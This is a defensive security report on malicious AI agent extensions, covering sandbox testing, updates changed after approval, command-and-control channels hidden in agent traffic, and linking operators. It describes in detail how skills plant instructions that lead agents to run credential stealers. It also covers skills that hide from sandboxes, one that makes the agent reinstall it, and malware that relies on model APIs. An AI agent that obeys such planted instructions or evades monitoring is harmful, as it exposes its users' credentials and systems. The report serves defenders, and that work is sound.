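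Some skills create their real instructions only when they run. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files and passes them to the agent as if they had come with the skill. Without this feature, detection of these skills fell from 95% to 30%. Turning off marker tracking hardly changed detection but raised false positives from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the network without stealing anything.

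In the researchers' own tests, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark and wrongly flagged 2% of 150 harmless samples. It caught 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, averaged over their original and disguised forms. Cisco's static scanner did better on the undisguised skills, catching 98.6% to SkillDetonate's 87.6%. Once the researchers disguised the skills, the scanner caught about 10%, while SkillDetonate caught between 84% and 91%. A sandbox run is therefore most valuable against attackers who try to get past scanners.

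The figure for real skills excludes 81 that the researchers could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of those, its detection rate on undisguised skills would drop to about 78%. In most of its actual misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. Others involved a server that no longer responded, a missing account or key, or a run that exceeded 15 minutes. A test took about two and a half minutes on average, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner.

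In Lan and Xiao's tests of their own system, Runtime Skill Audit caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones. In a further test, an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills, and the system still caught 19 or 20 of them in every round. However, the attacker chose its rewrites by how well they fooled static scanners, so the test does not show what would happen if attackers adapted to the sandbox itself.

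### Zenity's AI Total

Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents, launched AI Total in August 2026 as a free service that runs skills submitted by the public. A live agent uses each skill in a sandbox with decoy credentials and files. The service records the agent's actions, along with the addresses the skill contacts, the software packages it downloads and the files it opens. It bases its verdict on how this behavior compares with the skill's stated purpose.

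Zenity reports finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the dangerous ones had the agent download a file from an attacker's server and run it. Another skill changed the agent's standing instructions so the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Comparing files before and after a sandbox run would reveal this change.

These results show that sandbox runs can find real attacks, but not how many they miss. Zenity's *AI Total* page gives the number of skills tested only as "thousands," and neither the page nor the launch announcement gives a detection or false-positive rate. A headline on the page also states that one malicious skill reached 250,000 machines, but the underlying figure is 250,000 installs.

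Timing also affected what the service could find. The cloned skills that attackers later changed to steal credentials had more than 1.7 million total installs on skills.sh, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. A sandbox run before the change would have passed them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes tests run once the attack was active, in which the sandbox recorded the skills collecting credentials.

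### How many runs a rare trigger needs

Suppose a skill attacks only when a request contains an unusual word, which happens in 1% of test runs. The chance that the word appears in none of five runs is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the chance of triggering the attack at least once is only 4.9%. More generally, if a trigger occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it occurs at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

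| Share of runs that meet the trigger | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | about 28 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 298 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 2,994 |

At 60 seconds each, 298 runs of a single skill would take about five hours. Repeating this for the 4,287 suspicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested would take about 21,300 hours of container time. A registry could spread the runs over many machines, but it would still miss most triggers that occur once in a thousand runs.

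By the same formula, if an attack happens in 45% of runs, five runs will miss it about one time in twenty. Five clean runs are therefore good evidence only against attacks that happen in about half of runs or more.

The calculation also assumes that every run has the same independent chance of meeting the trigger, but repeating a request under identical conditions may not give a new chance. If the trigger is a date next March, 298 runs today are no more likely to meet it than one run. Varying the conditions is more useful, for example by setting the sandbox's clock forward, changing the machine's name or restarting the agent with its memory intact. Static scanning can help reviewers choose which conditions to vary, since a reviewer who finds a date check in a script knows which date to try.

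Repeating a test cannot reveal an attack that waits for a command the operator has not yet sent. A tester could imitate the operator's server, but would have to guess the command and its format. A long enough run may still record the extension's requests for commands. An agent in the ClawSwarm network checks in every 30 minutes, so a 60-second test might record its registration but would probably miss the next check-in.

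A skill can also look for signs of a sandbox, or have the agent look for them, and hold back the attack if there are any. *Cloak and Detonate* suggests more realistic sandboxes, simulated outside services and repeated runs with differently worded requests. It also proposes training an agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, including those an ordinary agent would decline. These measures would make hiding harder, but no test can guarantee that it has covered every condition that could trigger an attack.

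### How to treat a clean result

A clean run shows only that one version of an extension did nothing harmful that the sandbox recorded, with a particular model, set of files and set of tasks. The tester should keep the file hashes and the log, and record the model, the tasks and the length of the run. The log should also show that the agent used the extension, because otherwise the run is no evidence of safety. The result no longer applies once the publisher changes the extension or anything it fetches.

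A clean sandbox result is weaker evidence that a skill is safe if the attack needs a trigger that the test is unlikely to activate. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a skill is malicious. If the sandbox catches 88% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If the attack depends on a trigger that the test has only a 4.9% chance of activating, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.7%.

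A clean sandbox result can justify installing an ordinary tool with narrow permissions, but not a tool that can access backups or the company's main passwords. An organization should reject any extension that regularly fetches instructions from an outside server unless it trusts the server's operator, even if every instruction during the test was harmless.

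## Catching changes made after approval

An approval covers only the files and web pages a reviewer examined, as they were on the day of the review. An agent may use the extension for months afterwards, and three kinds of change can make the review out of date. The publisher can release a new version with different files. Somebody can edit a page the extension links to without changing the extension's files. Or a stranger can take over a domain the extension cites and control what the agent finds there, even if the publisher is honest.

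### The AIR experiment

The AIR test skill that reached a reported 26,000 agents depended on an edited page. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a promotional web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a public collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it shared the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

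For all setup instructions, the skill sent the agent to a documentation page on a domain that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried passed the package, including those that skills.sh uses. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to AIR, which used the emails to count the agents.

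Outsiders can check part of this story. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the submission and the skill's file, which was still online in September, and found no malicious line in the file. The opening steps have the agent treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install Stitch's software kit if it is missing, and not bother the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest skill for a new product would contain much the same instructions. The only thing wrong is the link's address, because Google hosts Stitch on its own domain.

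Other sources also support AIR's account of the weakness. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes. Anthropic's documentation also warns that outside content can change after someone has vetted a skill.

AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, for the presence of corporate accounts among them, and for the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to report a large number. The test collected only email addresses, so it did not demonstrate full control. A harmful script could have done only what each agent's access allowed.

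### One changed line in postmark-mcp

The package postmark-mcp was falsely presented as an MCP server from Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. Its publisher copied Postmark's code from GitHub and uploaded it to npm, where Postmark had not published a server. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the publisher.

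The package behaved well for about two days before the change. Koi, which discovered the change, made that period sound longer by describing a tool that had become part of developers' daily work over 15 good versions. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September, and the package was gone from npm by 25 September.

Koi also estimated that 300 organizations were sending the publisher 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as an organization that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, some presumably of the harmless early versions. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

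Several common checks would have missed the new line. In version 1.0.18, which also contained it, the email tool's description for the agent still didn't mention a blind copy. The server needed no new permission, because it was built to send email. The copies went out through Postmark's own service, so the user's machine did not contact an unfamiliar server. But when Snyk compared the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the blind copy was the only notable difference.

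### Linked content and domains with new owners

The money-radar skill fetched its publisher's product list on every use, so its behavior could change without an update. Unit 42 found that the list contained about 60 products in eight categories, and that each product had a tracked referral link. A reviewer could have rejected the skill before the list changed, because the domain that hosted it had appeared in earlier campaigns that tampered with text people copied from web pages.

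A skill's author may never have controlled the placeholder domains it cites. Programmers often invent a plausible domain to fill a gap in an example, and if nobody owns that name, anyone can register it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such domains cited in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains redirected some visitors to scams and hid this from others. Manifold observed the scam redirects on Macs. The count of 349 includes every skill found citing the domains, whether or not its agents visited them or its users lost money.

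The Hacker News (September 2026) described another placeholder domain, cited in more than 1,700 code repositories, that showed Windows users a page designed to trick them into running a command. Authors can avoid this problem by using example.com, which internet standards reserve for documentation.

A real project's domain can also expire. The network security company Infoblox counted 50,400 expired domains a day being re-registered under endings such as .com in the first half of 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Domain Security*. Few of these involve agents. In *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, Antipov (2026) describes 36 expired domains that still appeared in search results. A new owner could leave commands for AI agents on such domains, but Antipov adds that nobody had proved mass abuse.

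### The cloned skills that Zenity found

In July 2026, an attacker turned a family of popular skills malicious after people had started installing them. According to Zenity Labs, on 2 July the attacker copied the full source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a look-alike name. The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. The guide had agents download and run a program that searched for login keys, cloud passwords and other credentials.

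The skills were on the registry's trending list that same day and again later in July. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity but 22 days after the skills turned malicious.

Zenity cautions that the family's 1.7 million installs do not represent separate users. Individual skills had install counts near 300,000, and six of the skills had been on the trending list. If people usually installed all six together, 1.7 million installs would mean only about 283,000 installations of the set. The agent may never have opened the setup guide in some of those cases.

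The attacker placed the harmful command in the setup guide, where a quick review of the update could miss it. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the family pointed to the skill that contained the guide, so a skill could lead an agent to the command without containing it. The attacker also added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, five days before changing the skills.

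### What a hash check catches and misses

An organization can pin a version by recording the hash of every approved file and letting agents load the extension only if the installed files match. This check detects any edit to those files, but it does not show whether the edit is harmful. It also covers only the files themselves, so it misses changes to any page they link to.

Suppose a company approves a skill with two files, SKILL.md and send.py, and SKILL.md links to a setup page. The table shows how a hash check would respond to later events.

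| Event after approval | Do the files match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds a blind copy to send.py | No | Caught |
| The publisher corrects a spelling mistake in SKILL.md | No | Stopped for review, though harmless |
| The publisher adds a third file | The original two match | Caught only if the check rejects unlisted files |
| The publisher edits the linked setup page | Yes | Missed |
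| A stranger takes over the setup page's domain | Yes | Missed |
| A date arrives that triggers code already in send.py | Yes | Missed |

The check should reject unlisted files, because the attacker's setup guide in the cloned Paperclip skills was a new file. It should also cover every installed extension, not only those with updates. The Next Web describes a malicious skill that uninstalled Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and installed a copycat without telling the user.

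A version number is a weaker safeguard than a hash because the publisher chooses it. The settings file that Snyk published for postmark-mcp 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14. The mismatch may be only carelessness, but an inventory that relied on that file would have listed a malicious release as a harmless one.

A remote MCP server has no files on the user's machine to hash. An organization can instead record the server's tool descriptions, which are the names, explanations and input fields it sends to the agent. These descriptions influence what the model does, so any change to them calls for a new review. However, the server's operator can change what a tool does without changing its description. The remaining protection is to limit what data the server receives and what the agent may do with the server's responses.

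### Reviewing an update

The reviewer should compare each update with the last copy the organization approved, not with the publisher's previous release. Someone updating from postmark-mcp 1.0.15 to 1.0.18 would have seen that a blind copy had been added by comparing those two versions, but not by comparing 1.0.17 with 1.0.18, because both contained it. The comparison should include every file in the package and any other skill or repository that the instructions send the agent to.

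An update that adds a new outside address or permission should require a new approval, even if the rest of the update is routine. The rule has to cover email addresses as well as websites, or it would have missed postmark-mcp. It would have caught the cloned skills, because their setup guide introduced a new download server. In brand-landingpage, the wrong address was in the file from the start, so this rule would not have caught it. The reviewer should therefore confirm at the first approval that each domain belongs to the company it appears to belong to, starting from the company's own website rather than the link in the skill.

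The Hacker News recommends that organizations route new skills through a single source they control. This makes these rules much easier to apply, because agents install from the organization's approved copies and get a publisher's update only after a reviewer releases it.

### Copying linked instructions and rescanning

If an extension needs instructions from a web page, the reviewer can save the page in the package, point the extension to the saved copy and include that copy in the hash check. If someone had done this with brand-landingpage while the link still led to Google's documentation, AIR's later edit would have had no effect. Any software the agent installs by following the saved instructions also needs a fixed version. The main drawback is that the saved documentation goes out of date and someone has to update it.

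Extensions that use prices, weather or other live data have to fetch it online. An organization can restrict such an extension to one approved address and accept the data only in a fixed format, with no links or free text. This format would have removed money-radar's referral links, but the publisher could still have chosen which products to list.

Scheduled rescans are useful even when the files have not changed, because updated scanners can detect attacks that earlier versions missed. For pages that agents still read online, a rescan should also fetch the current version, compare it with the saved copy and check whether the domain has a new owner. With weekly rescans, a harmful edit could go unnoticed for up to seven days.

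Even frequent rescans can miss a page that serves different content to different visitors. The placeholder domains that redirected Mac users to scams might have sent a harmless page to a scanner on a Linux server. Rescans should therefore run from the same kinds of computer as the organization's agents. Legitimate pages also change often, which will cause false alarms, so for instructions, a saved copy is usually better than rescanning a live page.

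### Delayed updates and delayed security fixes

Pinning extensions to fixed versions protects an organization from malicious updates but also keeps it on old versions with known flaws. Many organizations therefore wait a set time before installing an update, hoping someone else will find any problem first. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. The attacker behind the cloned skills also published two malicious packages on PyPI, which allows a comparison.

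| Malicious release | Became available | Discovered or removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PyPI package | 13 July 2026 | Same day | Under two hours |
| Second PyPI package | 20 July 2026 | Same day | Within an hour |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 17 September 2025 | By 25 September | Up to 8 days |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 11 July 2026 | 2 August | 22 days |

A one-day wait would have been long enough for both PyPI packages. A two-week wait would also have covered postmark-mcp, but not the cloned skills. Waiting helps only if the organization checks for warnings before installing. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, identified postmark-mcp as malicious on 26 September, so an automatic check against the database would have blocked the update from then on.

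Four releases, three of them by the same attacker, are too few to establish the best waiting period. Two weeks seems reasonable for updates that only add features, because an organization loses little by receiving them late. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit, the delay gives them two more weeks to use it. The risk from waiting is greatest for an MCP server that handles messages or files from strangers, and smaller for a skill that contains only formatting advice.

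Security fixes should skip the waiting period but still be reviewed, because an attacker can label any release an urgent fix. The reviewer can usually compare a small update with the approved copy on the day it arrives. If the update is too large to review that quickly, the organization can switch the extension off until the review is finished. Agents lose a tool for a few days, but they don't run the vulnerable version or an unreviewed one.

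## Finding the command channel in agent traffic

A malicious extension that passes every review still has to contact the outside world to receive its operator's orders. Defenders can look for that contact, but agents also connect to many outside addresses in ordinary work. To judge a connection, defenders need to know which agent, task and extension caused it.

### Records that link a connection to its cause

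*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example attack to show what existing logs miss. A harmful instruction has an agent write a script and schedule it to run every hour. After the agent closes, the computer's scheduler starts the script, which connects to an attacker and gives them command-line access. The agent's log contains the original request and the command that scheduled the script, but not the script's later run or its connection to the attacker. The operating system's log records both and can link them to the agent's process, but not to a specific request in a session that contains many.

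An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (2025), links an agent's messages to events on the machine. According to Bao and colleagues, it checks which process started which, how close together in time the events were, and whether their text matches. It loses track of the scheduled script because the scheduler started the script, long after the agent had closed.

AgentLoupe, the researchers' tool, numbers each new request to the model and attaches that number to everything that results from the request. When the agent writes the script, the file gets the number. When the scheduler runs the file, the new process and its connection to the attacker inherit the number. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a later session followed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions.

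The tool slowed three ordinary tasks by at most 8%. The researchers tested it on only these two attacks and did not measure how often it makes a wrong link or misses a real one. It also captures messages to the model before they are encrypted, so its records contain whatever users typed.

AgentLoupe's number identifies a request to the model, not an extension. To trace a connection all the way back to an extension, an organization needs a record of:

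- the time, address and size of each outside connection, the program that made it, and the program that started that one
- the user request or scheduled task that the agent was working on
- each skill the agent loaded and each tool it called, with the file hashes from the inventory
- each file the agent wrote, including scheduled jobs and startup items
- the reply, whenever an extension fetches instructions

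Some tools already collect parts of this. Ullrich, of the SANS Internet Storm Center, lists openclaw-telemetry, a plugin that records every tool call, model request and session in OpenClaw. It chains the entries together so that later tampering can be detected. Like any plugin, it runs inside the agent, so it would not record the scheduled script. Microsoft lets customers of its security software search for agents and their MCP connections alongside process, file and network records, which covers more of the gap.

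### Why endpoint tools see only the agent

Endpoint tools, which monitor individual computers, record which program made each connection. A skill's instructions are text that the model reads, so they never appear in that record as a program. If a skill has the agent fetch a web page, the tool records that the agent, or a command-line shell it started, made a web request. The entry would look the same if a different skill or the user had asked for the page.

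MCP servers differ in this respect. A local server runs as its own process, so its connections appear under its own name. With a remote server, the log shows the agent connecting to the server's address, but not what the server then does with the data.

Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* uses existing endpoint data to attribute activity to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, "with caveats." This helps separate the agent's actions from the user's, but telling one skill's actions from another's still requires the agent's own log.

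Network records have gaps too. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' traffic and found that Claude Code passes web searches to the model provider, so the local network carries only traffic to the provider during a search. When the agent opens a page, the user's machine looks up the address and downloads the page itself, so the visit appears in local network records.

### Four tests for an outside connection

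A defender with these records can ask four questions about a connection, starting with the cheapest to answer:

1. Does the extension's documentation mention the address?
2. Is the address new or rare in the organization?
3. Does the contact happen at regular intervals?
4. Does the reply change what the agent does?

The inventory of extensions already lists the addresses in each extension's text and code, so a program can check for addresses that the documentation omits. Any it finds are a good reason to investigate. Being documented is only weak evidence that an address is safe, because the operator writes the documentation. The documentation for money-radar and the main ClawSwarm skill, for example, named their servers.

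A defender can find rare connections by counting how many machines contact each address, on how many days, and from which programs. Microsoft (2025) published such a search with its report on SesameOp, a backdoor that communicated through OpenAI's API. The search lists every program that contacts the API, with the number of machines and days. If a coding agent contacts the API from 400 machines every working day and a second program contacts it from only one, the second program is worth investigating, even though many machines contact the same address.

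Relying on rarity can cause both false alarms and missed detections. Some services create a new temporary public address each time a developer shares a program running on a laptop, so harmless traffic can look rare. It is better to count all addresses from such a service together. If 200 employees install the same malicious skill, its server will no longer look rare, but comparing the date of first contact with the date of installation can still link the server to the skill.

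### Measuring how regular a beacon is

An extension that contacts its operator every 30 minutes, as ClawSwarm's agents do, makes 48 contacts a day. The coefficient of variation measures how regular the contacts are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between them divided by the average gap.

| Pattern of contact | Gaps, in minutes | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
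| Fixed timer | Always 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Timer varied evenly by up to 20% | Between 24 and 36 | 30 | 3.46 | 0.12 |
| Random | Mostly short, a few very long | 30 | 30 | 1 |

For values spread evenly over a range, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12. The varied timer has a range of 12 minutes, so its standard deviation is 12/√12, or about 3.46 minutes. Dividing that by the 30-minute average gives a coefficient of about 0.12. If contact is equally likely at any moment, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average, so the coefficient is 1.

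One day of traffic is enough to distinguish a timer varied by 20% from random contact. With the 47 gaps between 48 contacts, the measured coefficient of variation would usually be between 0.10 and 0.13 for the varied timer and between about 0.7 and 1.3 for random contact.

Closing a laptop overnight can make a beacon much harder to detect. Suppose a machine is on from 9:00 to 17:30 and the extension contacts its operator exactly every 30 minutes, 18 times a day. Over two days there are 34 gaps of 30 minutes and one overnight gap of 15.5 hours. The overnight gap raises the coefficient of variation from 0 to about 2.7, so a perfectly regular beacon looks more irregular than random traffic. The defender can leave out the hours when the machine was off, or use a measure that a few extreme values barely affect.

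RITA, a tool that looks for beacons in network logs, takes the second approach. It measures how far the gaps between connections typically lie from their median and how lopsided their distribution is, then produces a score from 0 to 1. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) cites guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that treats a score of 0.8 or more as worth acting on.

Sohail tested RITA on eleven kinds of simulated traffic, including ordinary browsing, malware beacons and agents calling tools through MCP. RITA scored them all 0.0. Sohail concludes that RITA has a blind spot for agent traffic, in which the gaps vary with how long the model takes to generate a response. One simulated agent's gaps had a coefficient of variation of about 0.53, well above a timer's.

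The test does not support such a broad conclusion, because RITA also gave 0.0 to the simulated malware. Each run lasted 60 seconds and produced fewer than 12 connection records for the malware, too few for RITA to score. Another simulated agent sent requests at steady intervals, so irregular thinking time cannot explain its score. An extension that checks in every 30 minutes needs about six hours to make 12 contacts, so a fair test would have to run at least that long.

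### Harmless traffic on a timer

Software updaters also contact their servers on a schedule, and an agent whose owner has told it to check a project every half hour will produce the same gaps between connections as a beacon.

In July 2026, the security company Elastic investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had done several things that attackers also do. The agent sent a password to a temporary web address, repeated a request until the login page responded, and opened a tunnel from the internet to a program on the laptop. It also installed a job that checked the tunnel every 60 seconds. Elastic could not rule out an attack, but the evidence also fitted a developer using the agent to manage a dashboard remotely. Elastic advises keeping such alerts at high severity even when a trusted agent started the activity, reconstructing the whole session, and recording both explanations if the evidence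 fits both.

Suppose a company has 500 laptops, each with four harmless programs that use timers, and one laptop has a malicious skill. A perfect test for regular timing would return 2,001 results. If documentation explains 99% of the harmless ones, about 20 remain along with the malicious one, and a person can examine them all in a day or two. The timing test is therefore most useful after the tests for undocumented and rare addresses have shortened the list.

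### Replies that change what the agent does

The strongest evidence of a C2 channel is that the reply determines the agent's next action. For example, a reply from ClawSwarm can give the agent a new task, whereas a weather service's reply changes the numbers in the agent's answer.

A defender can test this in a sandbox by saving the suspicious reply and giving the agent the same task several times, half with the saved reply and half with a substitute that contains only plain data. If the agent opens files, runs commands or contacts new addresses only when it gets the saved reply, it is following instructions in that reply. The money-radar skill would be a harder case, because its replies changed only the links in the agent's advice. The comparison would show the changed links, but a person would have to decide whether they were harmful.

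The defender should save the reply the agent received rather than open the address later from another computer. A server like ClawSwarm's, which responds to each agent individually, might show another visitor something different.

This test requires the content of the reply. Encryption hides it from an ordinary network monitor, but the agent's log may contain it. An organization can also decrypt traffic at its own gateway. In Sohail's tests, this revealed the name of each MCP tool and its inputs, including commands and file paths. But a standard set of 44,236 detection rules produced no useful alert on the decrypted agent traffic. Those rules look for known malware, so an organization would have to write its own rules for the tools and inputs it considers suspicious.

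If the content is unavailable, the order of events can provide weaker evidence. An agent that repeatedly contacts the same server and then, within seconds, does something its user did not ask for is probably following that server's instructions.

### Channels through trusted services

An operator can exchange messages with malicious software through a service that the organization already uses, instead of running their own server. The address then looks familiar, and blocking it would disrupt legitimate work.

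| Service | Known malicious use | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging platforms | Skills sent stolen cryptocurrency keys through Telegram | Messages from an extension whose job does not involve messaging |
| Paste sites | Skills sent agents to setup instructions that the attacker could edit | A visit followed by a new command or program |
| File hosts | Skills for Windows led to password-protected malware | A download that scanners cannot open and the agent soon runs |
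| Model APIs | SesameOp picked up its commands from OpenAI's API | An unexpected program or account using the API |

Microsoft found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been in an organization's network for months. The operator left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The backdoor, which had a key to the same account, collected the commands, ran them and posted the encrypted results. It used OpenAI's service only for storage, without querying a model. A field in the account indicated whether the backdoor should wait, a command was ready, or a result had arrived.

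Network monitoring would have shown only encrypted connections to OpenAI's normal address. Microsoft found the backdoor on the infected machines by searching for Visual Studio tools that had loaded unusual program libraries. OpenAI could see the account, and disabled it and the key after Microsoft shared its findings. The backdoor created an entry in the account for each infected computer, so OpenAI could see machines that no single victim would know about.

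*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a September analysis from Cisco's research group Talos, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that queries up to four commercial models to decide what to do next. DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini each vote on a short list of actions, such as stealing passwords or making the malware survive a restart. The program carries out the winning action, so no person has to send it commands.

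Talos has not confirmed any real attack that used CLOSEDQUORUM. The public version contains placeholder keys, so Talos could examine the code but not observe the complete process. The design depends on companies that can refuse a request or close an account. If every model fails to answer, the program waits and tries again.

Each provider would see only the requests to its own model, which may look like those of many other customers. All of the malware's activity is visible only on the infected computer. In Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), Talos recommends looking for combinations of behavior instead of blocking addresses. Many legitimate programs contact one model provider, but few contact several while also reading the part of Windows that holds login secrets.

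A malicious extension could use the same channels as SesameOp and CLOSEDQUORUM, though neither is an agent extension. It would be harder to notice on a machine where an agent contacts a model provider all day, because the address would be neither new nor rare and the connection might even come from the agent's own process. The extension might still use a different account, so an organization that sends all its model requests through a gateway that can read them can look for access keys it did not issue.

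In 2025, Akamai, a network company, found malware that disguised its traffic as ordinary requests to a model. If such requests go to the attacker's own server, the address can reveal them even when the format looks right. In October 2026, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reported that Talos had observed another C2 system with built-in AI, this one in actual use.

### The malicious Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

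The clearest recent case of an extension with a C2 channel involves Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent and add-on marketplace. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the add-on that runs Claude Code inside the editor. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The notice names version 2.1.313, but Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor also listed 2.1.312, so defenders should search for both.

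The attackers had a stolen credential for the marketplace, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). They had first obtained a supplier's access key to stored records of Cursor's coding agents. Some of those records contained other access keys, which the attackers reportedly used to get further into Cursor's systems. An organization that keeps detailed agent logs should therefore remove passwords and keys before storing the logs, and restrict who can read them.

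OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious extension differed from the genuine version in only one file, which had 66 lines of malicious code in front of the normal program. This code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the user never opened Claude Code. It collected details about the user and machine, added the attacker's login key, and tried to open a tunnel through which the attacker could log in.

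Several signs gave the add-on away:

- It contacted a numeric internet address that had nothing to do with Anthropic or Cursor.
- It sent the machine's details in an unencrypted beacon, which a network monitor could read.
- Its background scripts retried the tunnel about every 60 seconds.
- A new key labeled "svc-telemetry" appeared in the list of keys accepted for remote login.
- A new startup item or scheduled task appeared, to keep the tunnel going.

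At one attempt a minute, a machine infected at the start of the 11 hours could have tried the tunnel more than 600 times before Cursor removed the add-on. The 60-second interval matched Elastic's ambiguous case, so timing alone would not have separated the two, but the unfamiliar address and the new login key distinguish them. The add-on also used two public services to look up the machine's internet address, though Cursor cautions that contact with those services does not by itself indicate infection.

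Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reports that Phorion, which sells security software for Macs, detected the backdoor. Hall found that a mistake in the backdoor's code usually kept it from turning on remote login on a Mac. A defender who searched only for attempts to turn on remote login would have missed many infected Macs, even though the beacon still went out. Hall also recommends searching for the fingerprint of the attacker's key, because the key's label is only a comment. Cursor's test for users looks for the label, which works for this version but would miss a copy with a different label.

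The background scripts also ran separately from the editor, so an endpoint log might attribute the later connections to the operating system's scheduler rather than to Cursor or Claude Code. AgentLoupe tries to solve this same attribution problem. An investigator could use the date the startup item appeared to trace the activity back to the add-on's installation.

Attackers had tampered with editor add-ons in a similar way before. In June 2026, Pluto Security described add-ons that mostly worked as usual but assigned each machine an identifying number and sent it to an outside server. The code Pluto Security examined only gathered information, so the main evidence was this beacon and a small file containing the number.

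### Measured detection rates

Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for the command-and-control channels of agent extensions. The closest measurement comes from the ANT study, which tested whether 13 existing methods could recognize malicious agent activity from encrypted traffic. Its malicious traffic came from agents doing hacking tasks assigned by a user, such as attacking a practice website, so the results may not apply to an extension that quietly checks in with its operator.

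The test contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of them had the same 90.4% accuracy as the program that called everything harmless and caught only 3 of the 20.

A method called Deep Fingerprinting did much better, catching 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagging 2 of the 189 harmless ones. If one run in a thousand were malicious, only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Li and colleagues hid the addresses from every method so that none could memorize which addresses were malicious. The results therefore show what timing and size can reveal, but not how well a defender who could also see the addresses would do.

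Ordinary agents can set off rules meant to catch attackers. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, examines a week of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules for C2 activity accounted for 34.0% of the silent alerts that agents set off, which Sophos records without blocking anything. Sophos does not report how many of these alerts were wrong or how much agent activity set off no alerts, so the figure is not a false-positive rate. But the examples it describes are mostly harmless, such as an agent that tried several download methods popular with attackers to install Python from its official site.

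An organization can measure its detection rate with a harmless test skill that contacts a server the organization controls. It could install the skill on a few machines, vary the interval between contacts and the type of service, and record how many of the channels its staff find and how long they take. It should also count the harmless connections they investigate, since too many would make the search impossible to keep up.

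## Linking extensions to one operator and spotting simultaneous activation

An investigator who has confirmed one malicious extension can use it to find others from the same operator. The inventory already contains most of the data needed for this search, but some kinds of match are much stronger evidence than others.

### Shared addresses and shared malware

The best evidence that two extensions have the same operator is a live attack server that both use. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, call shared infrastructure the most reliable signal at scale. They scanned 134,934 skills from three registries, and two reviewers confirmed 131 of the flagged skills as malicious. In five groups, totaling 19 skills, seemingly unrelated authors used the same attacker-controlled domain. Most of the malicious skills had no such link, so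 a search for shared addresses finds only part of what an operator has published.

Extensions from different operators can also share an address. Security tutorials reuse the same placeholder domains, so Etteib and colleagues excluded those. Unrelated people use the same paste sites and file hosts, so the exact page or account has to match. Rented servers change hands, so the extensions should also have used the address in the same period. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a precise search of ClawHub's entire public code repository for the address of one fake OpenClaw website.

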